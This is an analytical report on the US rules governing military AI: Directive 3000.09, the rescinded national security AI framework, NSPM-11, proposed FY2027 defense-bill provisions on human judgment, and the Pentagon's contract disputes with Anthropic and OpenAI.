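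The framework classed AI as high-impact when its output was a principal basis for "a decision or action" with significant risks, without specifying whose decision it had to be. The American analysts should therefore have followed the minimum practices when they used the software, even if an ally fired. But the framework could not bind the allied commander, who might have received only the coordinates, with no indication that a program had suggested them.

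The United States also receives intelligence from its allies. The framework covered AI that the US government, or someone acting for it, developed, used or bought. If an ally's software had picked the house and an American aircraft had bombed it, the framework would probably not have applied to the software. The American officer who approved the strike would still have had to follow the law of war, but might not have known there was an AI recommendation to question.

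US export law restricts the purposes for which buyers may use American weapons, and the Leahy laws prohibit aid to foreign military units when there is credible information that they have committed gross human rights violations. These laws can end US support for an abusive partner, but they do little about a well-meaning partner that trusts a list of targets too much. They were also written mainly with training and equipment in mind.

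### What the public could count

The framework's yearly inventory of high-impact uses was not public, and it probably did not have to include weapons. The yearly public count of waivers would also have left them out, because it counted waivers of the minimum practices. No published inventory or count under either document appears to include weapons.

A law for fiscal year 2025 requires the Secretary of Defense to report to the defense committees each year, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those reports could show Congress whether the review works. But they need not cover semi-autonomous weapons that software could make autonomous, or anything the CIA does, since it is outside the Defense Department.

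### Does existing law fill the gaps?

Defenders of the American approach reply that all of these activities are still subject to law. The law of war applies to every attack in an armed conflict, whatever the weapon. Lawyers review new weapons, rules of engagement limit their use, and commanders answer for what their forces do. In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, the Arms Control Association reports. The order has made this argument more important, because the law is the only limit left where no policy applies.

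The law of war supplies the most important rules for protecting civilians, but it does not prescribe how to test software or who must approve a weapon. The US government denies that the law of war requires human control as such. That law also applies only in armed conflict, so an armed robot at a border would normally come under constitutional and human rights law.

Legal reviews fill more of the gap for weapons than for anything else, and they must cover all applicable domestic and international law. But a lawyer can conclude that forces could use a missile lawfully without deciding whether the control screen gives a tired operator enough information. Rules of engagement can be more demanding, but they are usually secret and easy to relax.

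Command responsibility applies mostly after the fact. Commanders can be criminally liable for war crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. If software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and everyone involved acted in good faith, there may be no crime for which a commander could be liable. Just Security raises a similar doubt about a drone swarm that searches for tanks from a scattered formation. If the swarm's attack broke the law, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

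Assigning responsibility also requires evidence. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to record how systems select targets and to collect reports of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee evidently did not think existing rules guaranteed either practice.

Existing law still applies to the uses of force that the two documents left out, but it mostly forbids bad outcomes and leaves the precautions to the people in charge. The documents were valuable because they required certain checks before anyone got hurt. Existing law comes closest to replacing those checks in the case of semi-autonomous weapons, which the directive still covers in most respects. It is a much weaker substitute in the case of CIA weapons and targets passed to allies, where no public rule requires anyone to test the software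 or train the person who relies on it.

The table describes the position while both documents were in force.

| Gap | Outside the directive | Outside the framework | Remaining constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons AI at the CIA and other agencies | Entirely | The minimum practices, on the plain wording of the deference sentence | Presidential findings and reports to Congress for covert action; the law of war in armed conflict |
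| Cyber capabilities | Entirely | Software without AI, and uses that met neither high-impact test | Law of war; legal reviews; notices to Congress |
| Mines | Entirely | Mines without AI; unclear for mines with AI | Mine treaties, mainly on land; legal reviews |
| Unarmed platforms | Entirely | Only uses that were not high-impact | Law of war for any resulting strike |
| Early research | The senior review | General research; weapons research probably left to the directive | Senior review at formal development, if the weapon needs one |
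| Semi-autonomous weapons | The senior review, unless a change makes them autonomous | Probably the minimum practices | The directive's rules on testing, training and legal review |
| Weapons sold to allies | The buyer's use | The buyer's use | Export controls; the buyer's own legal duties |
| Targets passed to allies | Entirely, if the ally uses its own weapon | The ally's decision to strike | The ally's duties under the law of war; limits on US aid |
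| Public accountability | No duty to publish anything about individual weapons | Weapons probably absent from the inventory and the waiver count | Reports to the congressional defense committees |

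## Which rules apply since the framework was rescinded?

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the latest the Pentagon has published, still governs weapons with autonomous functions. Other military AI, including software that recommends targets, now falls under broad standards in NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026. NSPM-11 also ordered more detailed rules by 3 September, but it is unclear how many exist.

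### What the rescission removed

Section 3(f) of NSPM-11 ended NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on the day President Trump signed NSPM-11. The section does not name the framework, but NSM-25 did, so the framework is the most obvious example of associated guidance. The framework's prohibitions, high-impact list, minimum practices and deference sentence lapsed together.

The status of guidance that departments wrote for themselves under the framework is less clear. "Associated guidance" could include it, but section 3(e) orders department heads to update their policies after the new rules come out, which suggests that some existing policies stay in force until then. If the Pentagon had written internal instructions on the minimum practices, a program manager could reasonably have argued either way about whether they still applied.

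The White House allowed 90 days for replacement rules, so the old ones lapsed well before the new ones were due. Losing the framework's sentence deferring to the directive changed nothing for the Pentagon's own weapons, because the directive binds the Department independently. The loss may have mattered more at the CIA, because that sentence was the best argument that the directive's policies applied to the agency's weapons at all.

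### Has the Pentagon updated the directive?

In mid-August 2026, three weeks before the deadline, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still gave 25 January 2023 as the date of Directive 3000.09 and showed no amendments. No new version appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline.

The Pentagon may be late with the update, or it may have issued one without releasing it. NSPM-11 requires an update but not its publication. The official list of directives includes some that are classified and others that only people with a Department certificate can open. The Pentagon also kept its revised targeting doctrine private in April 2026. But both earlier versions of the directive were public, and the Secretary must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days, so delay seems more likely.

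NSPM-11 did not suspend the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 in the meantime, so the directive's standard on human judgment, senior review, four exemptions and waiver for urgent military need remain the last published rules. The directive still excludes systems that are not weapons, including targeting software such as Maven.

### What an update could change

Section 3(a) of NSPM-11 sets few requirements for the update's content. The update should ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and must be consistent with the memorandum's four policy pillars (adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability). The Pentagon does not have to keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" or the senior review.

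The adoption and assurance pillars could support different changes in the update. The adoption pillar requires agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which an official could cite as a reason to shorten the senior review or exempt more weapons from it. The assurance pillar requires AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed".

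NSPM-11 does not make clear what counts as corrective action. If it means stopping an attack under way, the update would have to be stricter than the 2023 version, which lets officials approve a munition that loses contact with its operator after launch. If fixing the software before the next launch is enough, the requirement adds little to the existing rules on testing.

The memorandum also defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals" who exercise authority to achieve a lawful objective. Software is not an individual, so it presumably cannot take a commander's place in that chain. But a commander could still order the use of an autonomous munition that searches an area and selects targets, as the 2023 directive allows.

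Lawyers and former officials disagree about how much will change. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, told NOTUS he was less concerned because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. That expectation is sensible for weapons that might hit friendly forces, but it is less reassuring about errors that mainly harm civilians, because a weapon can be reliable enough for the mission and still put bystanders at too much risk.

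Just Security recommends clearer definitions instead of an overhaul. One reason is that the 2023 definitions do not make clear how to classify software agents that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps, which the AI company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare". Such an agent might draft a strike plan, revise it as new intelligence arrived, and send orders to several units. Another reason is that projects such as Project Whiplash, which aims to build armed autonomous jet skis, could eventually produce fully autonomous weapons.

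The yearly review may prove as important as the first update. CSIS observes that the directive now has a fixed revision cycle for the first time, although NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to review the text every year, not to change it. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, gave a good reason for frequent review when he told NOTUS that an AI policy can be outdated within six months.

The disadvantage is that the rules would be less stable for weapons that take years to build. A munition might be approved for development under one version of the directive but need approval for fielding under a later one. If the standards had risen, engineers might have to redesign it. If the munition was nearly ready but could not meet the standards, officials would have an easy opportunity each year to lower them.

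### Assurance and accountability

Until more detailed rules appear, the assurance pillar is the main published White House standard for AI that helps with targeting. It requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", to comply with law and policy, and to undergo rigorous testing. The definition of robustness is fairly demanding, because a system must maintain its performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". Steerability means that people can shape a system's internal behavior to make it pursue the objectives they set.

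NSPM-11's pillar has no exception for weapons, and it applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. The AI in a CIA missile's seeker therefore has to meet the standard, whereas the framework left unclear which rules applied to that AI.

But the standard is much less detailed, and all four qualities describe the system itself. Targeting software could have all four even if a tired officer approved each of its recommendations after ten seconds. The framework's minimum practices also covered the people using the software, requiring agencies to counter overreliance and provide for human consideration or oversight.

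The accountability pillar is narrower than its name suggests. It prohibits using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, protects the privacy of American citizens, and makes commanders and agency heads answer for "these obligations". In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz interprets the memorandum more broadly, as making commanders responsible for ensuring that AI is used appropriately.

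The approving reference to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" in the introduction to NSPM-11 supports the broader interpretation, but the binding sentence covers only the obligations listed in the pillar. A commander who ordered a strike abroad based on a bad recommendation would still be accountable for it under the law of war and military discipline.

The White House left most of the detail to a new governance policy for AI in national security systems. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for such systems, had to issue the policy with the budget office by 3 September. It is unclear whether they did. A classified annex was due the same day, but if it exists, outsiders cannot read it.

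The governance policy could restore some of what the framework required. NSPM-11 calls for it to be consistent, "to the extent appropriate," with the rules for civilian AI, such as the budget office's memorandum M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10 in April 2025. M-25-21 keeps a category of high-impact AI with its own minimum practices. But the committee could decide that including this category is not appropriate, and nothing in NSPM-11 requires the policy to mention the use of force.

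Standard testing methods for national security AI and a joint strategy on risk management were due to White House officials by 3 October. These may matter more than the pillar. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, argues in the same article as Horowitz that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. For instance, "robust" could mean that software still recognizes trucks in fog, or that it still recognizes them after an enemy has painted them to look like ambulances. The testing methods would have to specify which meaning applies, but NSPM-11 allows officials to keep the methods classified.

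### The clauses on collateral damage and nuclear weapons

NSPM-11 has no equivalent of the framework's clause on collateral damage, which required rigorous testing and trained oversight for AI forecasts of civilian harm. The memorandum's introduction supports adopting AI by predicting that it will enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", but this prediction sets no condition for using AI.

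The clause's two conditions still apply in weaker forms. Like the clause, NSPM-11 requires testing, but it does not tie that testing to the system's well-defined uses. A headquarters could therefore argue that a tool tested only on isolated compounds was good enough to forecast deaths in an apartment block.

As for trained personnel, the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles require staff to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" when using AI, but the principles do not mention casualty estimates. The military's procedures for estimating collateral damage predate the framework and do not depend on it. The main protection lost in the rescission is that no official could waive the framework's two conditions.

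NSPM-11 also does not replace the nuclear clause, which required a human in the loop for critical steps before and after a president's decision. The clause's wording followed the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of Biden administration policy. Ending the clause removed a published ban on handing those steps over to software, but it did not authorize anyone to do so.

Other rules may still prevent it. The official list of directives includes a secret one from May 2023 on nuclear command, control and communications, which could contain a similar requirement. One could also argue from NSPM-11 that a president's order must pass through individuals, because the chain of command consists of individuals.

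That argument covers less than the framework's clause did. It might keep software from replacing an officer who carries out a launch order. But it would not obviously keep software from replacing the officers who tell the president whether an attack is under way, because advising the president is not the same as exercising command. A false alarm from an unsupervised program could be just as dangerous as an unauthorized launch. The Senate's draft defense bill for 2027 includes its own nuclear restriction but is not yet law.

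### What happened to the other rules on force

The table lists the framework's other rules that could affect the use of force, and the nearest equivalent to each in NSPM-11. The new governance policy could fill some of the gaps between the two.

| Framework rule | Nearest equivalent in NSPM-11 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for tracking people by biometrics alone | Ban on unauthorized or unlawful surveillance | Any rule specific to military action |
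| Safeguards for classifying people as security threats | General assurance standard | Special care for decisions about people |
| Safeguards for malicious software that acts without human oversight | Controllability | Any rule specific to cyber weapons |
| Assessment of risks, benefits and alternatives | AI should be "optimized" for its intended use | A duty to reject AI whose risks are too great |
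| Evaluation by someone not directly involved in development | None | The whole requirement |
| Operator training and measures against overreliance | A curriculum that covers the limitations of AI | Assessment of operators; any mention of automation bias |
| Human consideration or oversight of AI-based decisions | The ability to monitor a system and correct it | Any duty for a person to consider the output |
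| Order to follow the Political Declaration on military AI | None | The order, though the declaration itself is a separate document |
| Yearly inventory and public count of waivers | Reporting requirements in the new governance policy | Any stated duty to publish |

If the headquarters in the earlier example attacked the rocket workshop in December 2026 instead of November 2025, it would no longer have to ask whether the software's nomination was high-impact. The software would still need testing, but no published White House rule would require trained staff to take responsibility for the estimate that five civilians lived next door. The directive would govern the bomb as before, and the officer who approved the strike would have the same duties under the law of war.

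### Do the Pentagon's AI principles still stand?

The 2023 directive relies on the Secretary of Defense's memorandum of 21 February 2020, which adopted the five AI ethical principles, and on the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy.

Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 cast doubt on both documents. According to NOTUS, it called for an "AI-first" force. The Arms Control Association reports that the accompanying demand for "any lawful use" of suppliers' models implied that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints. But a plan to reassess the documents does not cancel them, and it is unclear whether the Department has formally withdrawn either one.

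The five principles are fairly secure for weapons as long as the 2023 directive remains in force, because the directive reprints them in full. Even if Hegseth canceled the 2020 memorandum, people using AI in weapons would still have to exercise appropriate judgment and care, and engineers would have to make it possible to deactivate a system that behaved in unintended ways.

The responsible AI strategy is more vulnerable because the directive only cites it. For example, the Department of Defense requires weapons to use "robust AI" but refers readers to the strategy for the definition. If the Department withdrew the strategy without amending the directive, reviewers would have to check a weapon against a document no longer in force. NSPM-11 has its own definition of robustness, which the update could adopt.

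Fewer safeguards apply to software that is not a weapon, such as Maven. The directive does not apply the principles to Maven, so they depend on the 2020 memorandum there. If that memorandum is no longer in force, neither is the requirement of "judgment and care" in using AI to find targets.

### Is the new memorandum deregulation?

The White House presents NSPM-11 as a way to fix "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". It also argues that competitors are fielding autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the memorandum "a new framework" that will meet surging demand for AI while ensuring responsible use.

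Neither text gives an example of a military system that the old rules delayed. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon applied the minimum practices to any particular system, so they probably did not slow the Pentagon down much. The White House has a better argument about the future, since the practices would have taken more staff time as AI spread through the armed forces.

Some outside experts see the memorandum as a serious attempt at governance. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco welcomed the memorandum's call for updated military policies and more technical staff. Nguyen denies that it is deregulation and thinks it requires both speed and safeguards. He writes that in practice AI must be tested before deployment, monitored while it runs, and "severable the moment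 it goes wrong". However, NSPM-11 requires the ability to take corrective action but does not expressly require an off switch.

Horowitz finds "more continuity than change" in the policy itself. That is right so far for weapons, because the same directive still applies, but much less accurate for targeting software, which is no longer covered by the minimum practices or the clause on casualty estimates. His main doubt is about the officials who will carry out the policy. He argues that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances.

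EPIC, a civil-liberties group, accuses NSPM-11 of paying "lip service" to rights without telling agencies how to protect them. It also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy of American citizens, although constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. The criticism about missing instructions is even stronger for strikes abroad, where most people at risk are neither citizens nor residents and the accountability pillar offers them no protection.

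Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, has focused on the danger to American forces. Gallego (2026) sent Hegseth six questions about the update on 12 June, including how it would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by targeting software's recommendations, and whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) first reported the letter.

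Gallego also raised a rarely discussed risk. An enemy might deliberately trick an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to US forces. A Pentagon eager to field weapons quickly has its own reasons to take this seriously, because one such incident could harm it more than a few months of extra testing would.

The deadline for answering the letter was 26 June. Gallego had received no answers when speaking to NOTUS before that deadline, about a week after sending the letter.

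### Who would approve weapons for an Autonomous Warfare Command?

Hegseth has also begun to reorganize the offices that buy and use autonomous weapons. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Hegseth ordered in the summer the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. On 30 September he announced plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters.

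*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a planning memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The command's mission includes working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned systems. The planners want it to have powers like those of a military service, including over acquisition, and were to discuss those powers with Congress by the end of December. None of the milestones in the article concerns approving weapons under the directive.

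The directive generally separates the organizations that develop weapons, mainly the military departments and defense agencies, from the combatant commands that use them. US Special Operations Command is the only combatant command that the directive names in both roles.

The new command could become a weapons developer, but the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 does not give it a developer's duties. If it started buying its own weapons, someone would have to decide who certified its operators and arranged its legal reviews. A command with a mission to build quickly might certify its own training too easily, although the services already face similar pressure.

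The senior review would still apply to any non-exempt autonomous weapon, whichever part of the Pentagon bought it. According to Vincent, the planners wrote that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Nothing in the article suggests that they want the new commander to approve autonomous weapons in place of the three senior officials. Hegseth could make that change by amending the directive, which NSPM-11 already requires him to update.

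## Can a law or a contract secure human judgment?

President Trump ended the framework with one sentence of a memorandum, and the Secretary of Defense can reissue Directive 3000.09 without consent from outside the executive branch. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), sent to the armed services committees, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that officials can rewrite the directive at any time "with no vote in Congress". A statute would last longer, because only Congress can repeal it. A contract might also help if a company refused to supply AI without limits on its use.

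### What Congress already requires

Three laws make the Pentagon report to Congress on autonomous weapons, according to the March 2026 primer from the Congressional Research Service. Each is part of a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy:

- Section 251 of the act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary to tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, and to describe and explain it.
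- Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires notice to Congress of any waiver under the directive.

These laws require the Pentagon to report to Congress but do not otherwise restrict it. The Secretary could delete the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the directive and comply with section 251 by sending the committees a letter three weeks later. Reporting can still restrain officials, who may hesitate to grant a waiver they will have to disclose. But all three reporting duties concern the directive or autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon could change how it uses targeting software such as Maven without triggering any of them.

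The primer lists no law that requires human control of nuclear weapons. The 2025 act comes closest. It states as US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. This statement is weaker than a ban because it sets no penalty or approval procedure. Unlike the framework's nuclear clause, it survived NSPM-11, because a president cannot rescind a statute.

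### Is the 2027 defense bill law?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was not law on 8 December 2026. The text with that date still has a blank space for the bill number. It combines sections from both chambers' earlier versions and provides for a joint explanatory statement, which negotiators normally write to accompany a compromise. Its autonomy provisions include standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones and requirements for uncrewed surface vessels.

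The proposals on human judgment described below come from committee versions of the FY2027 NDAA and separate bills from May to July 2026. Negotiators may have changed or dropped any of them. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both chambers' versions as efforts to limit the Pentagon's power over policy.

### What the Senate committee approved

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June, five days after President Trump signed NSPM-11. Section 1647 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) concerns autonomous weapons and AI capabilities, and section 1653 concerns human oversight of the use of force.

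According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The second phrase appears in the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Kelly added the provision to keep lethal force under human authority.

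Neither phrase has a settled meaning. A commander could take "ultimate responsibility" for a strike by accepting the blame, without having examined it. The committee's list of required features is more useful. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control if something failed. The weapon would also have to give them enough data to monitor it and keep records of how it selected targets. A munition that loses contact with its operator after launch would have difficulty meeting these requirements, but the directive allows senior officials to approve one.

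The bill would also ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This goes further than the directive's central sentence, which mainly governs how engineers design a weapon. But the Pentagon would still decide which level is appropriate, at least at first, and American courts seldom second-guess decisions made in combat. Congress would have to enforce the ban mainly through hearings and funding. This can be uncomfortable for officials. For example, Field notes that the Senate version restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

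The committee's text would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of a nuclear weapon. The framework's clause was broader because it also protected the human role in informing the president and carrying out the order. The committee did not adopt a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, to also ban AI from nuclear targeting.

### How the Senate's model would change the review

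The committee's text largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June. The bill copies many of the directive's checks almost word for word, but it changes who performs them and when.

The bill's review would begin before prototyping and so cover some of the early work that the directive's senior review misses. One official, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, would verify the weapon before prototyping and again before fielding, consulting the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs the second time. The directive requires three officials to agree each time. The bill would therefore remove the Under Secretary for Policy and leave the decision to the official in charge of developing new technology, who may be more inclined to approve the weapon. But each verification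 would expire after three years, so a weapon could not rely on one approval for decades.

The Coons-Reed bill's waiver rules are almost the reverse of the directive's. The directive lets the Deputy Secretary waive the senior review but never the legal review. The bill contains no waiver for its main review, but it would let the Under Secretary temporarily waive an updated legal review because of a real conflict or a "compelling national interest".

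The bill also tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive never does. It creates two levels, based on the risk to human life or safety if a weapon fails to act as designed. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high risk. Because the levels describe danger rather than judgment, the designers of a loitering munition would know that it clearly belongs in Level 2, but not whether a person has to approve each target.

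A weapon that nobody continuously monitors could still qualify for an exemption. The Secretary would first have to complete the review and find the weapon safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The Secretary would then notify the defense committees, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. This veto would give Congress much more power than notice after the fact, but it might not survive a legal challenge. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress veto an executive decision, and a veto by a single committee is harder to defend.

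### Would the proposals reach targeting software?

The Coons-Reed bill applies to any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as to weapons, which seems broad enough to cover Maven. But its exceptions include "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", the same wording that excludes Maven from the directive.

The Pentagon could cite that exception to argue that the bill doesn't cover Maven. Supporters of the bill could reply that the list of exceptions covers only "categories of autonomous weapon systems", and that separate rules for AI capabilities would be nearly pointless if the bill exempted all software that is not a weapon. The supporters' reading fits the bill as a whole better, but the wording allows either.

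Even if it covered Maven, the bill's risk levels would be a poor fit for targeting software. Software belongs in Level 2 if it uses certain protected personal data, or if its failure would severely affect the mission it was built for. Neither test mentions civilians, although reducing civilian harm is a stated purpose of the levels. A program that occasionally mistook a clinic for a weapons store might stay in Level 1 if it usually helped the headquarters find its targets.

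The House version is much clearer about scope. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would order the Pentagon to revise its policies, including the directive, to cover AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on using force. The examples given, as quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, are operational planning, target development, "weaponeering" (matching weapons to targets) and recommending engagements. Maven does most of these things. In the earlier rocket workshop example, the new rules would cover the AI's nomination of the building and its suggestion of a bomb.

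Section 1513 leaves the content of those rules largely to the Pentagon. The updated policies would need to include requirements for approval, testing, human involvement and auditability, adjusted to the risk, but the committee's summary gives no minimum for any of them. The Pentagon could meet the human involvement requirement with wording as flexible as its current wording.

Some flexibility in the law may be useful, because a detailed statute could require a check long after better software had made it unnecessary. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, told the magazine that AI targeting systems call for legislative oversight "at a minimum", but he expected the restrictions would be hard to loosen quickly enough as the technology improved.

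Two separate bills are more specific. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which two Democrats and a Republican introduced in the House in July. For the Act's first five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. An officer could not confirm the rocket workshop by running the same photographs through a second AI program, but might send a patrol or consult an informant.

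That rule gives the reviewer evidence independent of the software, which addresses a weakness in human approval that none of the other proposals clearly covers. It would also slow a campaign that depends on processing thousands of targets, and commanders may find it hard to identify sources in which AI played no part. The bill's general rule on lethal force is looser. It requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", so oversight alone would be enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) also calls for procedures to identify the commander or operator responsible for authorizing force.

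The *HALO Act* (2026), from U.S. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons whose AI generates, prioritizes or recommends targets. It would probably not cover Maven, because Maven is not a weapon system.

### Anthropic's attempt to set limits by contract

A supplier can act without waiting for Congress, because it negotiates terms before the customer uses its product. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, in line with Secretary Hegseth's demand that suppliers allow "any lawful use".

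The Pentagon canceled Anthropic's contract and designated the company a supply-chain risk. This label lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds, mainly to keep out products that an adversary could sabotage. The government designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged both designations.

The courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that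 month. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The two rulings can coexist because the California court objected to the government's motive, while the appeals court accepted the government's security concern. Together, they leave a supplier in a weak position, because it may have a constitutional right to argue publicly for limits on its product but can still lose government business if judges accept that its technical control over the product is dangerous. Neither ruling gives the public a right to insist on human judgment.

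The dispute has influenced Congress. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), from Senator Chris Coons' office, presents the Coons-Reed bill as following Pentagon attempts to "blacklist and discriminate against" AI companies that insisted on safeguards.

Anthropic's terms would not have restricted most targeting software even if the Pentagon had accepted them. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites reports that US forces used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran and in Operation Absolute Resolve, the raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. A person approves Maven's targets, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover it. ARI argues that the most urgent problem is the spread of modern AI into a wider set of military tasks, rather than autonomy itself.

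### OpenAI's agreement and the date on the directive

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in late February 2026. Its published account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), lists three limits, one of which is that OpenAI's technology would not direct autonomous weapons.

The contract language in OpenAI's account is narrower than that. It allows all lawful purposes, and it bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. It also cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023, for the duty to test AI in weapons rigorously before deployment.

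The contract's bar depends on a requirement for human control, which the directive mostly does not contain. The 2023 text requires weapons to allow appropriate human *judgment*, and US officials have explained for years that this does not mean human *control*. The Pentagon could therefore argue that no policy requires human control of an autonomous munition that has passed the senior review, so the contract permits OpenAI's model to direct it. OpenAI could answer that both sides understood "control" more loosely, but the published wording offers little support for that reading.

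If a contractual limit depends on Pentagon policy, the Pentagon can also loosen the limit by rewriting the policy. That would reduce the supplier's protection without anyone amending or breaching the contract. The framework has the same weakness because it defers to the directive.

A contract can guard against later policy changes by fixing the date of the policy it incorporates. If it incorporated the directive "as of 25 January 2023", the Pentagon would still have to follow the 2023 rules in its dealings with that supplier. OpenAI maintained that its agreement works this way for both surveillance and autonomous weapons, so that later changes in law or policy would not loosen the limits. That would be valuable now that NSPM-11 has ordered an update of the directive.

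The protection may be less complete than OpenAI suggested. The published language attaches the date to the testing duty, while the bar on directing weapons refers to Department policy in general, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the bar follows current policy. A fixed date also preserves the old text's exemptions and its waiver for urgent military need. A supplier can enforce a limit only if it discovers a violation, which is difficult when the work is secret.

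Besides the agreement's wording, OpenAI relied on supplying its models only through the cloud, keeping control of its own safety systems, and involving staff with security clearances. It reasoned that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the weapon, which the agreement did not provide. Supplying the models only through the cloud is a real obstacle to using them in a munition that has no data link, but less of one to using them in headquarters software that chooses targets and sends orders to a launcher over a network.

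### NSPM-11's rules for suppliers

Three months later, NSPM-11 made this kind of technical safeguard harder to keep. Section 2(c) of the White House memorandum orders agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that US personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

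The sentence is ambiguous. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* interprets it as barring companies from disabling, degrading or modifying a system without prior approval. On a stricter reading, approval applies only to modifications, and a supplier must not be able to disable the system at all.

The rule in NSPM-11 concerns what a supplier is able to do. A written promise by the Pentagon not to put a model in autonomous weapons doesn't give the supplier any technical means of stopping that use, so the rule does not clearly forbid such a promise. But a company that runs its model in its own cloud and controls the safety filters can block a request. If US personnel depend on that model, the company seems to have the ability that agencies must now remove. NSPM-11 therefore threatens OpenAI's technical safeguards more directly than it threatens the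 contract's wording.

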